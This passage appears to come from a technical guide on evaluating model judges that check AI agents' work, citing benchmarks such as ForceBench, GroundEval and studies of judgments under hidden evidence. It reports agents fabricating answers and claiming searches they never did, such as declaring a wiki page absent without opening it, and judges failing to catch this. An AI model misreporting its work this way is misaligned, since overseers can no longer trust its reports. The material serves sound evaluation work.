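The check catches 80% of the planted errors, but it would catch only 60% of real ones if each kind of error is weighted by how often the agent makes it. Small samples add uncertainty, since a check that catches 20 out of 20 errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

Overstated conclusions are hard to plant well. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set, ForceBench, that is a good example to follow. Each item has a cited passage and two versions of a claim, one that the passage supports and one that goes slightly too far in one of five ways.

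| Overstatement | What changes |
|---|---|
| Relation | An association becomes a cause |
| Certainty | "May" becomes "will" |
| Scope | A finding about one group becomes general |
| Time | A dated statement becomes a current one |
| Number | A range becomes an exact figure |

For example, a passage gives the number of people infected by one Ebola patient as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the overstated claim gives it as 2.0. Two annotators reviewed every candidate separately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and then settled their differences. They rejected pairs in which the stronger version also added a new fact, since a checker could catch those without noticing the overstatement.

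Four model judges then scored both versions of 198 claims. When asked an ordinary question about support, they failed to score the sound version higher in 47.2% of cases. When the prompt told them to consider whether the passage justified the strength of the wording, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. Ties count as failures, and the judges still scored the sound version higher on average, so 47.2% doesn't mean they were guessing. But a tie doesn't help a harness choose which wording to publish. A simple program that looked for shared words and for lost qualifiers such as "may" failed in 23.2% of cases, about as often as the judges with the better prompt, though its rules target the same five overstatements.

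A checker's test set should include correct claims as well as errors, because a checker that rejects everything would otherwise get full marks. The correct claims should include arithmetic, general knowledge and honest reports of failure. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which tests agents rather than checkers, also includes controls. It has 750 tasks in which the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers, and 250 controls that need no tool.

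Errors that agents made by themselves are a useful supplement to planted ones. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested judges on 59 agent runs in which experts had marked 281 errors. A set of specialised judges, each looking at one aspect such as tool calls or logical consistency, identified 267 of the errors, while a single judge with a general prompt identified at most 154. The researchers wrote the prompts using a separate half of the data, so the judges hadn't seen the answers. But these counts don't include false alarms, and several judges have more chances to raise one. Averaged across the judges, agreement with people was 73.1%, which is much less impressive than finding 267 of 281 errors.

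People also need to check the labels, especially if a model assigned them. Sethi and colleagues compared 30 of their judge's labels with a person's. In tasks that asked for a value the tool didn't offer, the judge had marked ten truthful refusals as false excuses, and the person disagreed with all ten. Sethi and colleagues then left 336 of their 1,024 tasks out of the main analysis.

The grading rules should be final before anyone sees the results. Jeffries listed in advance which claims each answer could and couldn't make. Two models graded the answers and agreed on 1,147 of 1,199, and a person settled the rest. In a separate blind sample, a person agreed with the final grade on 35 of 36 answers.

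### Testing with the evidence the checker will see

A checker that does well when tested on complete transcripts can do worse in use, where it may see only a sub-agent's conclusion or a shortened history. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured this in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* with seven models on four sets of recorded agent runs. Each model judged a run with its full history and then again with part of it hidden.

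| What was hidden | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several tool calls, shown as one combined action | 31.0% |
| The work behind a delegated result | 30.9% |
| Older steps, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

A lost verdict is one that became wrong or that disappeared because the model declined to decide. The distinction between these outcomes matters more than the total. The next table covers the runs with combined actions.

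| Method | Became wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Identify the evidence, then judge | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identify the evidence, judge, then audit the verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

By the total, judging directly looks best. But a model that can't see the evidence ought to decline, and the harness can respond to a missing verdict by supplying more evidence or asking a person. It has no such warning when a verdict is wrong. (The comparison is approximate, because each row includes only the verdicts that the method got right with the full history.)

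Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same incomplete evidence recovered only 22.5% to 33.1%, while restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. The harness should therefore restore the hidden steps before it queries a judge again. Some verdicts recovered without new evidence, which suggests that the judges were unstable, so the hidden steps may not explain every loss.

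The test for older steps was in one respect milder than ordinary compaction, because the marker contained no false statements. With a summary, the judge may read a false claim, such as that revenue went "up 3%".

A judge that sees only the final answer is in an even weaker position. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to find out whether someone had created a page in a company's internal wiki on a certain date. The agent reported that no such page existed, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Two model judges read the question and the answer, and scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. One praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date.

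GroundEval scores the answer and the log of calls separately, using code. For questions about whether something is absent, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the search a weight of 0.7:

> 0.3 × 0.000 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191

The judges had neither the log nor the correct answer, so the example doesn't show that they would have misread the log. Because this answer was wrong, comparing it with the correct one would have been enough to fail it. The log is needed when an agent says "no such page exists" without looking and happens to be right. In Flynt's tests, marking only the answers would have favoured an agent without tools, which scored 0.487 on such answers, over the same model with tools, which scored 0.359.

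Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about an invented company. For each question, the method requires a list of places the agent should search. Software drafts this list from an observed run and a person corrects it, which is practical for a test set but not for every question a user might ask.

### Agreement between judges

If two judges often disagree about the same runs, at least one of them is often wrong. Kaynar and colleagues first asked two models to sort 216 runs by behaviour, with categories such as retry loops, drift and fabrication. The models chose the same category for 67% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58. The researchers then had the models compare each final answer with the correct one and label it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Agreement rose to 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. Having fewer categories makes raw agreement more likely, but kappa partly corrects for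 that. The judges could also rely on the known answer instead of interpreting what the agent had been doing.

High agreement doesn't make a judge right. All three of Jeffries's verifiers accepted the same 30 false answers when the tool's wording was incomplete. Jia and colleagues ran their judges repeatedly on the same runs and measured an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect), but a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake every time. A developer needs some hand-labelled claims to detect these mistakes, and should rerun the judge on them whenever the judge, its prompt or the wording of a tool's output changes.
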